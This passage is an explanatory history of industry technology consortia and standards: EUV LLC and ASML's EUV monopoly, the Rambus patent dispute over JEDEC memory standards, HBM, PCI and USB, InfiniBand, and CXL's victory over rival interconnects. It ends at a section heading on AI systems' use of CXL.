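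EUV LLC's main product was a complete prototype called the engineering test stand. NISTEP, a Japanese government research institute, reported that the test stand could print features of 70 nanometres and that its developers expected it to reach 30. Moore had wanted a machine for trial production by 2002. When EUV LLC closed in 2004, it had shown that the parts could work together, but not that a factory could make money with them. The light was too weak, the masks had defects, and nobody knew how long the mirrors would last. One speaker at a 2005 conference predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

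The delay in extreme ultraviolet lithography did less damage than chipmakers had feared, because engineers kept finding ways to print finer patterns with older light sources, as they had during Japan's VLSI project.

### Why Nikon and Canon stayed out

EUV LLC wanted to license its technology to toolmakers rather than build machines for sale itself. The biggest toolmakers were Japanese. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) put Nikon's share of the world market at 50%, Canon's at 29% and ASML's at 10%. American toolmakers together had less than 10%.

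Intel wanted the big foreign toolmakers to take part so that the technology would reach factories quickly. Intel's *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997) listed Nikon and ASML as supporters, along with two American toolmakers, Silicon Valley Group (SVG) and Ultratech Stepper. EUV LLC was soon negotiating a licence with Nikon. To meet political objections, it proposed requiring foreign licensees to manufacture in the United States for the first two years.

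Critics in Washington did not think this was enough. They pointed out that American taxpayers had paid for the early research, and warned that Nikon might use it to finish off the American lithography industry. Supporters replied that the chipmakers were now paying for the work and should be free to choose the best suppliers. They added that the law allowed foreign companies to take part and that export controls already covered the technology.

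According to Physics Today (1998), Nikon and Canon were out by July 1998, as the critics had wanted, and Intel had licensed the technology to SVG and promised a licence to Ultratech. ASML stayed in and caused little alarm because it was still small. VerWey concludes that the US government effectively blocked the Japanese toolmakers.

ASML still had to negotiate its entry, over objections from some officials. VerWey reports that ASML promised to build an American factory comparable in size to its Dutch one and to buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers. It also agreed to share what it learned from EUCLIDES, a European research programme that it led with the German optics company Zeiss. ASML signed its contract with EUV LLC in June 1999. At the time, it was also developing an alternative to EUV, an electron-beam machine, with Applied Materials, as Photonics Online's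 *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) noted. ASML dropped that project in early 2001, citing the promise of EUV.

### ASML buys its American rival

In October 2000 ASML agreed to buy SVG, which already had an EUV licence. The US committee that reviews foreign takeovers spent seven months on the deal. Its main worry was Tinsley Laboratories, an SVG subsidiary that polished mirrors and brought in about 2% of SVG's revenue. The committee approved the purchase on the condition that ASML try to sell Tinsley or run it under restrictions, according to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001). ASML sold Tinsley that December but kept Tinsley's chipmaking equipment work, according to Semiconductor Digest's *ASML sells Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics*.

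The $1.2 billion purchase of SVG made ASML the world's largest lithography company. It also brought ASML closer to Intel, one of SVG's main customers, which had lobbied for the takeover because it doubted that SVG could deliver an EUV machine. The takeover left no American company making the most advanced lithography machines, since Ultratech concentrated on cheaper, less precise ones. The government had kept Nikon out of the consortium partly to protect American toolmakers, but three years later it allowed a Dutch company to buy the most important of them.

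Some American suppliers benefited from EUV. Cymer of San Diego developed the light source, and ASML bought the company after a $2.5 billion offer in 2012. In 2022 ASML's plant in Wilton, Connecticut, had more than 2,000 employees, according to the US Department of Commerce. The defence company TRW had also worked on light sources for EUV LLC, but Northrop Grumman bought TRW, stopped the work and gave the patents to a university.

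### Chipmakers buy shares in ASML

By 2012 ASML was the only company still developing EUV machines. An early model cost $120 million, compared with the $15–20 million toolmakers had quoted in 2001, and was still too slow for mass production. ASML asked its largest customers to help pay for the remaining development.

Through ASML's customer co-investment programme, Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of the company for €3.85 billion and promised €1.38 billion for research over five years. ASML (2012) gives exact figures for TSMC's contributions. The research figures for Intel and Samsung in the table are approximate, derived from the programme's total and Intel's overall commitment of about €3.3 billion.

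| Customer | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Promised for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.51 billion | about €0.8 billion |
| TSMC | 5% | €0.84 billion | €0.28 billion |
| Samsung | 3% | €0.50 billion | about €0.3 billion |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

Only the research money helped to develop the machines. ASML returned all the money from the share sale to its other shareholders, as it explained when Samsung joined. That was about three quarters of the €5 billion that people often describe as an investment in EUV. The research money also paid for a second project, to build machines for 450-millimetre wafers, a size chipmakers never adopted.

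The customers that invested got few special rights and could vote their shares only in exceptional circumstances. Chipmakers that had not invested could buy the same machines. ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, said in Silicon Semiconductor that the results would benefit the whole industry and were "not restricted" to the investors.

The shares also let the investors recover some of the benefit that their research funding gave to others. If the research raised ASML's value by €1 billion, Intel's 15% stake would gain €150 million, even if Samsung and TSMC bought all the machines.

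Intel had done the most to pay for EUV, but it had shared the research without being able to ensure that it would benefit first. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV in 2019, while Intel had trouble with its own manufacturing and did not begin using the technology in volume until 2023.

### imec, a permanent shared laboratory

EUV LLC lasted for seven years and the co-investment programme for five. Competing companies have worked together for four decades at imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium. The government of Flanders founded imec in 1984 as a non-profit organisation, close to the local university. It began with fewer than 100 people and now has more than 5,000. The Flemish government still contributes funding, but most of imec's income comes from companies that pay for research.

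Imec runs a factory-scale clean room where chipmakers, toolmakers and materials suppliers can test new processes without interrupting their own production. In 2006 ASML sent one of its first two prototype EUV machines there and the other to a research college in Albany, New York. Chipmakers could then learn to use EUV years before they had to buy a machine, and ASML could work with several future customers at once to find faults in the machines.

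Companies usually join an imec research programme on a particular subject, pay a fee and send some of their engineers. All partners can use the programme's general results, but none has exclusive rights to them. When a partner's engineers invent something with imec's, the partner and imec can own it jointly. A company can also pay for a separate project and keep the results to itself. For example, if three chipmakers join a programme on light-sensitive coatings, all three learn which coatings print the cleanest lines, but one of them can pay imec to adapt a coating to its own chip design and keep the recipe secret.

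Like Japan's VLSI laboratory, imec separates research on common problems from work on products. But it belongs to none of its industrial partners and can replace those that leave. It also doesn't have to favour one country's companies, a requirement that caused trouble for both SEMATECH and EUV LLC. In March 2025 imec and ASML signed a new five-year agreement that gives imec access to ASML's whole range of machines, according to ASML (2025). These include the newest EUV machines, which have an NA of 0.55 and, by the formula above, can print features of about 7 nanometres.

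### Did the consortium create a monopoly?

The main criticism of EUV LLC concerns its licensing. The consortium controlled the results of the world's best-funded EUV programme, but the two largest toolmakers could not license them. VerWey quotes a former head of the consortium, who wrote that its failure to foresee the government's ban on Japanese licensees had prevented a competitive market from developing. Intel then supported the sale of SVG to ASML, which left one strong licensee instead of two.

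EUV LLC also had no rule to keep several suppliers in the market. Unlike the firms in a multi-source agreement, its members did not write a specification for interchangeable products, which would have been hard for a machine with 100,000 parts. They wanted a working machine as soon as possible and had no plan in case only one company could make it.

Nikon and Canon still had access to EUV research. Japan started its own publicly funded programme in 1998 and had reported a prototype by 2002. Researchers from Japan, Europe and the United States met at a yearly workshop from 1999, and the Japanese and American programmes began working more closely in 2001. Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep it committed to EUV. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, 13 years after Nikon lost its chance of a licence. Both had also spent heavily on other technologies that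 failed, Canon on X-rays and Nikon on electron beams.

The cost of development might have limited the market to one supplier in any case. Suppose it costs €6 billion to develop an EUV machine, and the industry buys 50 machines a year at €40 million more than each costs to build. A single supplier earns back its investment in three years. Two suppliers that split the market need six years each, and longer if they compete on price. Even without a competitor, ASML needed help from its customers to finish developing the machine.

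EUV LLC probably made a monopoly more likely but did not make it inevitable. The licensing ban, which the government imposed against Intel's wishes, denied Nikon and Canon access to American research at an important stage. But a licence would not have paid for the decade of expensive engineering that followed, and ASML, Cymer and the German laser maker TRUMPF solved the hardest remaining problem, the light source, long after EUV LLC had closed. The sale of SVG looks like a smaller loss to competition, since its customer Intel did not believe SVG could build the machine.

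ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines in 2026. The newsletter writer Winston reports that it delivered 48 of them in 2025, that its total sales were €32.7 billion, and that some of the hardest parts each come from a single qualified supplier. The newest model costs about $350 million. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. Canon is trying to compete with a different method, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. But Fortune (2024) reported that Canon has acknowledged that chipmakers have built their factories around EUV and will find it difficult to switch.

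## Memory standards and the Rambus patent dispute

EUV LLC's members wanted a working machine and ended up with a single supplier. Companies that buy memory chips instead insisted on common specifications, so that they could replace one maker's chips with another's. JEDEC, a standards body, writes those specifications. In the 1990s one of its members, Rambus, drafted patent claims to cover JEDEC's standards while JEDEC was still developing them, and the resulting lawsuits lasted more than a decade.

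### How JEDEC writes a memory standard

JEDEC, originally the Joint Electron Device Engineering Council, has nearly 300 member companies, according to TechTarget. Each company has one vote on a proposal, and the board of directors votes on any standard a committee approves. In the 1990s, the committee for DRAM, the main working memory of a computer, included firms that made the chips, firms that bought them and makers of connected parts.

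A DRAM chip exchanges signals with the rest of the computer, so the chipmaker and the computer's designer must use the same voltages, timing and commands. Computer makers that design for the JEDEC standard can buy from whichever chipmaker is cheapest, and chipmakers that follow it can sell to all of them. JEDEC-compliant chips made up more than 96% of DRAM sales between 2004 and 2008, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 9.12.2009* (2009).

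A patent that covers such a standard is therefore very valuable. Under a disclosure rule, members are asked to tell the committee about relevant patents before it votes, while it can still choose another technique or ask the owner for a RAND promise. This had worked for JEDEC before. In *Opinion of the Commission on Remedy*, Majoras, then chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), recounts that JEDEC approved a patented technology in 1990 after Digital Equipment Corporation agreed to license it for a 1% royalty. In 1992 JEDEC accepted another from Motorola, which had promised RAND terms.

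JEDEC's 1993 manual required committee chairs to remind participants to report any patents or pending patents that might be involved in their work. It did not mention applications that a company planned to change, and this gap later mattered a great deal in court.

### How Rambus patented features of the standards

Michael Farmwald and Mark Horowitz founded Rambus in March 1990 to sell a faster DRAM design, when processors were improving more quickly than memory. Rambus made no chips and earned its income from royalties. It hoped that its design, RDRAM, would become the de facto standard, but most manufacturers did not want to pay for it and used JEDEC's designs instead.

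Rambus applied for its first patent in April 1990, with a 62-page description and 150 claims. The description explains the invention, and the claims define what the patent owner can stop others from using. US law lets an applicant add claims later if the original description supports them, and the new claims keep the original filing date. Rambus could therefore study a draft standard in 1992, find features mentioned in its 1990 description, and write claims to cover them.

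The dispute with the FTC concerned four features.

| Feature | What it does | First JEDEC standard to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable CAS latency | Sets how many clock cycles the chip waits before it delivers data | SDRAM, 1993 |
| Programmable burst length | Sets how much data the chip sends for each request | SDRAM, 1993 |
| On-chip PLL/DLL | Keeps the chip's timing in step with the computer's clock | DDR SDRAM, 1999 |
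| Dual-edge clocking | Transfers data twice per clock cycle, as the signal rises and as it falls | DDR SDRAM, 1999 |

Rambus attended a JEDEC meeting as a guest in December 1991 and joined in February 1992. Harbour's 2006 opinion for a unanimous FTC, *In the Matter of Rambus, Inc*, uses the company's e-mails and its lawyers' notes to reconstruct what followed. In May 1992 Rambus's chief executive, Geoff Tate, called a meeting to discuss which patent claims to add and what the company had to tell JEDEC. That summer JEDEC held a vote on programmable latency and burst length and asked members about relevant patents. Rambus voted against the proposal, giving technical reasons, and did not mention that it was working on claims for both features.

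JEDEC gave final approval to the SDRAM standard in May 1993. A week earlier, Rambus had filed a claim on programmable latency that one of its engineers described as "directed against SDRAMs." Rambus did much the same with the next standard, DDR. Its JEDEC representative, Richard Crisp, argued in May 1995 against warning JEDEC of a problem that the members could "easily work around." In October, Rambus filed claims on on-chip timing circuits. A week later, it received a JEDEC survey about the same circuits and did not reply.

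Rambus's lawyers had warned that a court might refuse to enforce its patents if its behaviour at JEDEC had led other companies to think it would not enforce them. Rambus stopped attending meetings after December 1995 and resigned in June 1996. Its resignation letter listed its patents but left out the only one it then held that it believed covered JEDEC's work. Crisp continued to get news of the committee from informants, one of whom he called "deep throat." In 1997 Tate told executives not to let customers know that DDR might infringe, because "our leverage is better to wait."

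Rambus argued that it had given JEDEC fair notice. In September 1993 it had disclosed one patent, whose description was substantially the same as those in its later applications. It had also told the committee in 1995 that its silence should not be taken as a sign of whether a proposal infringed its patents. But the disclosed patent's claims did not cover the standards, and members could not see the claims that did.

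JEDEC published the DDR standard in August 1999. Rambus sued Hitachi in January 2000, and by November companies with more than 40% of the SDRAM and DDR market had taken licences.

### What Rambus gained by waiting

Harbour called Rambus's strategy "hold up." In a hold up, companies committed to a standard will pay the patent owner for the invention and also to avoid the cost of switching.

Suppose a chipmaker expects to sell $5 billion of memory chips over the life of a standard. Before the committee votes, the chipmaker could choose an unpatented technique that would add $25 million to its costs, so it will pay at most $25 million, or 0.5% of sales, for the patented one. Once its factories are making the chips, switching would also require $150 million of new designs and tests, so it will pay up to $175 million, or 3.5%. The extra $150 million comes entirely from the delay, since the invention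 is no better than before.

The difficulty of switching standards goes beyond a single chipmaker's costs, because a chip that follows a different standard is useless unless other companies change too. The European Commission pointed out that processor makers would have to design new chips and computer makers would have to test new systems. All of them would first have to agree on a replacement standard.

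The royalties for RDRAM give some idea of what chipmakers would have agreed in advance to pay. They negotiated these licences before they were tied to the technology, and the rates averaged 1–2% at high volumes. RDRAM also used many more Rambus inventions than the JEDEC standards did, so Majoras started from 1% and reduced it to 0.5% for DDR. SDRAM used only two of the four features, so she set its rate at 0.25%. She admitted that nobody could calculate the adjustment exactly. Rambus was charging 3.5% for DDR in 2009, according to the European Commission press release *Antitrust*. World DRAM sales had exceeded $34 billion the year before, so each percentage point on the whole market would have been worth more than $340 million a year.

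### Infineon and the limits of the disclosure rule

Rambus sued the German chipmaker Infineon in 2000, and Infineon accused it of fraud in return. A jury in Virginia found that Rambus had committed fraud on both standards, but the trial judge threw out the DDR verdict because Rambus had left JEDEC before formal work on that standard began.

In 2003 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, threw out the SDRAM verdict too. Writing for the majority in *Rambus Inc v. Infineon Technologies Ag*, Rader (2003) said that JEDEC's policy did not expressly require members to disclose anything. The court still assumed they had a duty to disclose, because they had behaved as if they did. But it limited that duty to patent claims that a company would reasonably need to license to follow the standard, and it excluded plans to write new claims. It found too little evidence that Rambus had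 withheld any such claims. Judge Prost dissented.

Rader complained of "a staggering lack of defining details" in the policy. He noted that more than 50 companies on the committee had disclosed only five applications and 60 patents, which suggested that they too had understood the duty narrowly. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (InternetNews, *High Court Denies Infineon Vs. Rambus Appeal*), and Infineon took a licence in 2005.

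The ruling was hard on companies that had trusted the process, but a broad unwritten duty to disclose would have left members guessing which unfinished ideas to reveal to competitors. JEDEC's lawyer also testified that antitrust law discouraged members from discussing future plans.

### The FTC wins, then loses

The FTC filed its own complaint in 2002. An administrative judge dismissed it, but the five commissioners reversed that decision in July 2006 and found that Rambus had unlawfully monopolised the markets for the four technologies. The FTC only had to show that its case was more likely true than not, which was a lower standard of proof than the Virginia jury had to apply. The commissioners also had evidence from about 30 industry witnesses outside Rambus, whereas Commissioner Harbour counted only two in the Federal Circuit's record. Harbour conceded that JEDEC's policies were "not a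 model of clarity" but concluded that Rambus's conduct as a whole had deceived the members.

In February 2007 the FTC ordered Rambus to charge no more than Majoras's rates for three years and nothing after that. Two commissioners wanted Rambus to license the patents for free immediately. The majority refused because it did not have enough evidence that JEDEC would have chosen other technologies if it had known about the patents.

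This admission helped Rambus win its appeal. The FTC had argued that an honest disclosure would have led JEDEC either to choose different technologies or to demand a RAND promise, but it had not established which was more likely. In *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2008), the D.C. Circuit assumed that Rambus's silence harmed competition if JEDEC would otherwise have chosen different technologies, because the silence would have kept rivals out of the standard. If JEDEC would only have demanded a RAND promise, Rambus would have had its monopoly anyway, and its silence merely let it charge more. The court held that a lawful monopolist does not break US monopoly law just by using deception to raise its price. Since the FTC had not ruled out this second possibility, it had not proved its case.

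In the example above, the chipmaker could pay seven times as much for the patent without any rival technology losing a customer. The FTC and some legal scholars argued that higher royalties also distort competition among the companies that pay them. The court accepted that the royalties affected those companies, but held that this was not enough to establish monopolization.

The decision makes hidden patents hard to attack under US monopoly law. The FTC must prove what a committee would have done with information it never had, even though nobody knows because the company hid that information. Majoras had wanted to resolve plausible doubts against Rambus for this reason, but the D.C. Circuit left the burden of proof on the FTC and added that it had serious concerns about the evidence of deception. The FTC asked the Supreme Court to review the case (*Federal Trade Commission v. Rambus Incorporated*),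 but the court declined in 2009.

### The European settlement

The European Commission took a different approach, treating the high royalty itself as the possible abuse. It provisionally concluded that JEDEC would probably have designed its standards around Rambus's patents had it known about them, because chipmakers disliked royalties and had workable alternatives. It also thought that Rambus might have abused its dominant position by charging more than it could have without the alleged deception. On this theory, the Commission needed to prove that withholding the information had distorted JEDEC's decision, but not that Rambus had broken a particular JEDEC rule.

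The Commission never made a final finding because Rambus settled in December 2009. Rambus (2009) stressed that it had paid no fine and that the Commission had made no finding of liability. The settlement covered future royalties worldwide but did not refund past ones.

| Royalty, as a share of chip sales | Where the rate came from |
|---|---|
| 1–2% on average | RDRAM licences from the 1990s, which covered more inventions |
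| 0.25% for SDRAM and 0.5% for DDR | The FTC's 2007 order, which the appeals court overturned in 2008 |
| 3.5% for DDR | Rambus's price before the European settlement |
| Nothing for SDRAM and DDR, up to 1.5% for DDR2 and DDR3 | The European settlement, for five years from 2009 |

### Stricter patent rules and their cost

JEDEC rewrote its policy in June 2010. The *Patent Policy* now requires companies to disclose any patent claims they own and know to be potentially essential, though they do not have to search for them. To join a committee, they must also agree to license on RAND terms. A company unwilling to do so must give notice and leave the committee within 120 days, but it cannot use this exit for technology it proposed itself. If a company sells a patent, its licensing commitment must bind the new owner.

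Some other standards groups go further and require royalty-free licences. Members of the group behind Bluetooth, for example, license the patents needed for its specifications to each other at no charge. This prevents arguments over what royalty is reasonable, but it suits companies that earn their money from products better than those that earn it from royalties. A patent pool usually combines many owners' patents into one licence and charges for it. ip fray's *Via Licensing Alliance calls on DRAM SEP owners* reports that a pool manager has invited the owners of standard-essential DRAM patents to form a pool.

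Stricter rules can also drive inventors away. Rambus wrote in its resignation letter that its licensing terms might not be consistent with those of standards bodies. After it left, JEDEC could no longer hold it to a RAND promise. Harbour added that her ruling did not threaten companies that filed patents while watching a standards body's work without ever joining it. So a rule that binds only members may push out the companies whose patents pose the greatest risk.

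How serious this is depends on the rule. *Rambus v. Infineon*, a law journal note on the case, argues that a broad duty to disclose encourages competition between technologies for a place in the standard and has little effect on the incentive to invent. This seems plausible, because an owner that discloses a patent can still charge for it. Limits on licensing are more controversial. In 2015 the IEEE began to require patent owners to be willing to license chipmakers, even if they would rather collect royalties on finished products. Access Advance's *Does FRAND or Competition Law Mandate Licensing Chips* (2021) argues that the results give other standards bodies no reason to copy the change, but Access Advance runs patent pools and has an interest in the outcome.

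RAND promises have not ended disputes over memory patents. Samsung asked a court to declare that it did not infringe patents belonging to Netlist, a memory-module company. Samsung argued that if the patents were essential to JEDEC standards, as Netlist insisted, Netlist had broken its promise to license them on RAND terms.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data to most leading AI accelerators. Its makers stack DRAM chips and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits beside the accelerator in the same package, and its bottom chip, called the base die, passes data between the DRAM chips and the accelerator.

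AMD wanted faster memory for its graphics processors and developed HBM with the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix. SK Hynix made the first HBM chips in 2013, JEDEC published a standard that October, and AMD sold the first graphics card with HBM in 2015. Standardisation gave AMD the prospect of a second supplier, and Samsung was making the next version, HBM2, by 2016. Micron backed a different kind of stacked memory and did not sell HBM until 2020.

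The standard fixes how the stack communicates with the accelerator, including the number of connections, the commands and the timing. The first version had 1,024 data connections, each carrying one gigabit per second, or 128 gigabytes per second in total. HBM4, which JEDEC published in April 2025, has 2,048 connections at up to eight gigabits per second, or about two terabytes per second in total. The standard lets each maker decide how to manufacture the DRAM and bond the layers together. Much of the difficulty is in these steps, since one bad layer or connection can ruin a whole stack.

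Following the standard also does not guarantee sales. Accelerator makers test each supplier's stacks before they buy, and Samsung needed more than a year to get its 12-layer HBM3E through Nvidia's tests. SK Hynix designed its HBM4, the next generation, to run at more than ten gigabits per second per connection, well above the JEDEC figure.

Custom base dies could make HBM less interchangeable. SK Hynix has TSMC manufacture its HBM4 base dies, while Samsung uses its own factories. More advanced manufacturing leaves room on the base die for a customer's own circuits, which can free space on the accelerator. But a customer that moves part of its design into one supplier's stack can't simply switch to another supplier's. In 2026 the memory makers are selling HBM4 with standard base dies and preparing custom ones for its successor, HBM4E.

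Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix and Micron had found buyers for their planned 2026 output before the year began. The open specification let competitors enter, but they still needed factories and the skill to make reliable stacks. Open standards did not keep the number of suppliers high in ordinary DRAM either. Harbour listed nine major DRAM manufacturers in the 1990s, all of which could make chips to JEDEC's standards. Price wars and the cost of new factories drove most of them to merge or leave the business, and the same three companies now dominate that market. HBM also takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves these companies with less capacity for other memory.

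## InfiniBand, CXL and the rival links between processors

Rambus tried to collect royalties on the way memory chips exchange data with the rest of a computer. Intel gave up royalties on two other connections, PCI and USB, because it expected better computers to increase sales of its processors. Both connections became universal. Intel also backed two later links for data centres, InfiniBand and CXL, but neither ended up serving the purpose its founders had planned.

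### Why Intel gave away PCI and USB

A bus carries data between a computer's processor and its other parts, such as graphics and network cards. In the late 1980s, IBM tried to charge other companies for using its Micro Channel bus. Koenig (2008) recalls that a license cost hundreds of dollars and that almost no other company adopted the bus.

Intel's research group, Intel Architecture Labs, started work on PCI around 1990. VESA, a standards body for graphics hardware, was preparing a faster bus for video cards and expected Intel to support it. According to Smith's *The Sneaky Standard*, Intel pulled out two weeks before VESA's planned announcement and formed a competing group with IBM, Compaq, NCR and DEC. PCI was more ambitious than VESA's bus. It could connect up to ten devices of different kinds, and Intel intended it to let computer makers keep one circuit board for several generations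 of processor.

Any company could build PCI products without paying Intel. Gawer and Henderson (2005), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, drew on 72 interviews with Intel managers to explain why. Gerald Holzhammer, who ran the lab, told them that Intel had 80–90% of the market for PC processors and could grow only if the whole market grew. Another manager pointed out that a faster processor needs a faster supply of data; PCI was five times as fast as the bus before it.

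Suppose Intel sells 50 million processors a year at a profit of $100 each. A royalty of $1 on each of five PCI parts per computer would bring in $250 million. Licensing PCI for free would earn Intel the same amount if it raised processor sales by 5%.

Intel's rivals had their own reasons to accept PCI. DEC's Alpha processor competed with Intel's, but DEC had designed four buses for its own machines and wanted a single replacement. With PCI, it could also use cards that other firms made for PCs. According to *They Called Him Mr. USB* (2026), DEC's decision to adopt PCI encouraged Microsoft to get involved. The DEC engineer Jim Pappas assured Microsoft that PCI was "completely open", and Intel later hired him to run USB.

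A company that built on Intel's interface still took a risk, because Intel also sold PCI and USB chips and could have favoured its own divisions. To reassure competitors, Intel gave the Architecture Labs no profit target and separated the people who wrote the USB specification from those who designed Intel's products. The lab also gave its USB circuit designs to competing chipmakers, which Pappas said made Intel's own chip division "livid". Gawer and Henderson found that Intel shared its intellectual property in 18 of the 20 projects that affected how other products connected to its processors. But they interviewed no outside companies, so they could not tell how much competitors trusted these arrangements.

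Competitors also had little choice because Intel, though it had given up the royalties, kept much of its control over how the PC developed. It sold PCI chips in large volumes to establish the bus. IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard developed a faster version, PCI-X, but it never caught on in PCs. Smith suggests this was probably because Intel did not support it. Engineers at Intel and Microsoft typically wrote about 80% of a new specification before asking PC makers to adopt it, according to *They Called Him Mr. USB*.

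### How InfiniBand lost its original purpose

By the late 1990s PCI was too slow for busy servers because devices on a PCI bus share the same wires and have to take turns. Two groups proposed replacing it with a switched network, in which many pairs of devices can exchange data at once. Intel led one group, Next Generation I/O, which included Dell and Sun. Compaq, IBM and Hewlett-Packard led the other, Future I/O. Two incompatible kinds of server would have split the market, so in 1999 the groups merged their proposals into InfiniBand.

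NVIDIA's *Introduction to InfiniBand*, originally a white paper by the Israeli chipmaker Mellanox, presented InfiniBand as the common connection for the next generation of servers and storage. InfiniBand's backers included Intel, Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard. In February 2001, when only Mellanox and Intel had chips ready, Mellanox forecast demand for 3.5 million InfiniBand servers in 2004 (Shapiro, 2001, *Mellanox Jumps Out With InfiniBand Product Family*).

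Intel dropped InfiniBand in May 2002 in favor of PCI Express, a faster successor to PCI that came out in 2003 and worked with software written for PCI. Microsoft then abandoned its plan to build InfiniBand into its next server software. Information Age predicted that Mellanox and the other small suppliers would struggle to sell their products without support from Intel and Microsoft. IBM, Sun and Dell stayed committed, according to ServerWatch's *InfiniBand Group Sharply, Evenly Divided*. IBM and Dell wanted InfiniBand partly for clusters.

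Clusters were a smaller market, but they suited InfiniBand well. A supercomputer divides a calculation among thousands of processors, which often have to wait for each other's results. InfiniBand shortens the wait with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving that machine's processor. NVIDIA's *How RDMA Became the Fuel for Fast Networks* describes supercomputing as RDMA's first success. In 2010 the InfiniBand association published RoCE, a standard for using RDMA over Ethernet.

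### Open on paper, one supplier in practice

The InfiniBand association's membership remained broad. The IT History Society lists Cray, HP, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Oracle on its steering committee alongside Mellanox. But most of these companies bought or resold InfiniBand equipment, and fewer and fewer firms designed the chips. Mellanox bought Voltaire, a maker of InfiniBand switches, in 2011. Intel returned to the business in 2012 by buying the InfiniBand division of QLogic, Mellanox's main remaining competitor, but then developed a separate link called Omni-Path, which it spun off in 2020. That year Nvidia bought Mellanox, which held nearly all of the InfiniBand market, for about $7 billion.

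An open standard lets other companies compete, but, as with EUV machines, the market has to be large enough for them to recover their development costs. Suppose each new generation of network chips costs $300 million to develop. If customers buy a million InfiniBand adapters at a profit of $400 each before development costs, a single supplier makes $100 million, but two that split the market equally lose $100 million each. If customers buy ten million Ethernet adapters at a profit of $100 each, three equal suppliers can all make money. When InfiniBand lost its place in ordinary servers, it also lost the sales that could have supported several chipmakers.

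A newcomer also had to keep up with Mellanox. According to Kennedy, who runs the hardware site ServeTheHome, Mellanox would make its network chips faster in one generation and have them take over more of the processor's work in the next. Intel's first 100-gigabit Ethernet controllers reached the market in the same quarter as Mellanox's 200-gigabit products. Following the InfiniBand specification would have made a competitor's chips compatible, but would not have made them as fast or given them the extra functions customers had come to use.

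### What cache coherence means

A processor keeps copies of the data it uses most in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, but these copies can go out of date. Suppose an accelerator copies a shop's stock level, 7, from main memory, and the processor then changes the original to 6. The accelerator will keep calculating with 7 unless it is notified of the change. Cache coherence is a set of rules that prevents this. *CXL Deep Dive* (Patel, 2022) compares a system without it to a post office whose letters are out of date by the time they arrive.

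PCI Express does not let an accelerator keep coherent copies of main memory. Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger (2023) explain in *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* that software has to move whole data structures to the accelerator and back, and stop the processor from using them in the meantime. On a coherent link such as CXL, the processor tracks which devices have copies. Before it changes a value that the accelerator has copied, it signals the accelerator to mark its copy as invalid, and the accelerator fetches the new value when it next needs it. To change the value itself, the accelerator must first get sole control of it.

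### Three open standards against Intel

Processor makers already had coherent links, such as Intel's QPI and AMD's Infinity Fabric, but each worked mainly with its owner's chips. In 2016 three groups, none led by Intel, set out to write an open alternative.

| Standard | Main backers | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIX (2016) | AMD, Arm, Huawei and Xilinx, later Ampere | Coherent links between processors and accelerators | CXL replaced it |
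| Gen-Z (2016) | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with Dell, AMD and the main memory makers | Memory that many servers in a rack can share | Gave its specifications and assets to the CXL Consortium in 2022 |
| OpenCAPI (2016) | IBM, with Google, AMD, Nvidia and Micron | Attaching accelerators and memory to any make of processor | Agreed in 2022 to give its specifications and assets to the CXL Consortium |
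| CXL (2019) | Intel, with Alibaba, Cisco, Dell, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Huawei, Meta and Microsoft | Coherent links from processors to accelerators and extra memory | In use, mainly for extra memory |

AMD and IBM joined all three of the earlier groups, so membership was a poor guide to what a company would build.

Patel argues that CXL succeeded because Intel made more than 90% of server processors. An accelerator can use a coherent link only if the processor at the other end supports it. Without Intel's support, a company could sell a CCIX or OpenCAPI accelerator for fewer than one server in ten. CXL had the backing of Intel and several of the largest server buyers from the first day.

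CXL also reuses the wiring and electrical signals of PCI Express. A CXL device fits into a PCI Express slot and starts up as a PCI Express device, then switches to CXL if the processor supports it. Chipmakers can therefore reuse much of their existing design work, and customers can mix old and new equipment. But CCIX also extended PCI Express, as Carr (2024) notes in *Proprietary Interconnects and CXL*, so this advantage alone cannot explain why CXL beat it.

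Das Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Intel and one at Microsoft, stress that CXL leaves most of the work of coherence to the main processor and requires little of the device. Earlier coherent links usually required every chip to follow the same complicated rules, which was difficult because manufacturers handle coherence in different ways. CXL's design made devices easier to build, though it also suited Intel, which sold main processors.

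CXL arrived three years after its rivals, but the delay did it little harm. Intel had been considering a coherent form of PCI Express since 2005 and had found version 3.0 too slow for sharing memory among many servers. Version 5.0, four times as fast, was ready in 2019. Intel then donated its own specification to a new consortium, which published it as CXL 1.0.

The other groups soon gave way to CXL. When IBM joined CXL's board, Steve Fields, its chief engineer for Power systems, said CXL had "achieved enough momentum" to ensure broad participation, according to TechPowerUp. Gen-Z agreed in 2020 to make its technology work with CXL, and closed down in 2022 after handing over its assets. The CXL Consortium promised to keep the Gen-Z specification on its website for five years. In August 2022, OpenCAPI's president, Bob Szabo, said uniting around one organisation would bring the best business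 results for the industry (CXL Consortium, 2022). Jim Pappas, the chairman who welcomed Gen-Z's members to CXL, had run USB. He led 77 standards initiatives at Intel before he retired in 2024, according to *Sunny Days, Setting Standards* (2026).

### How AI systems use CXL in 2026

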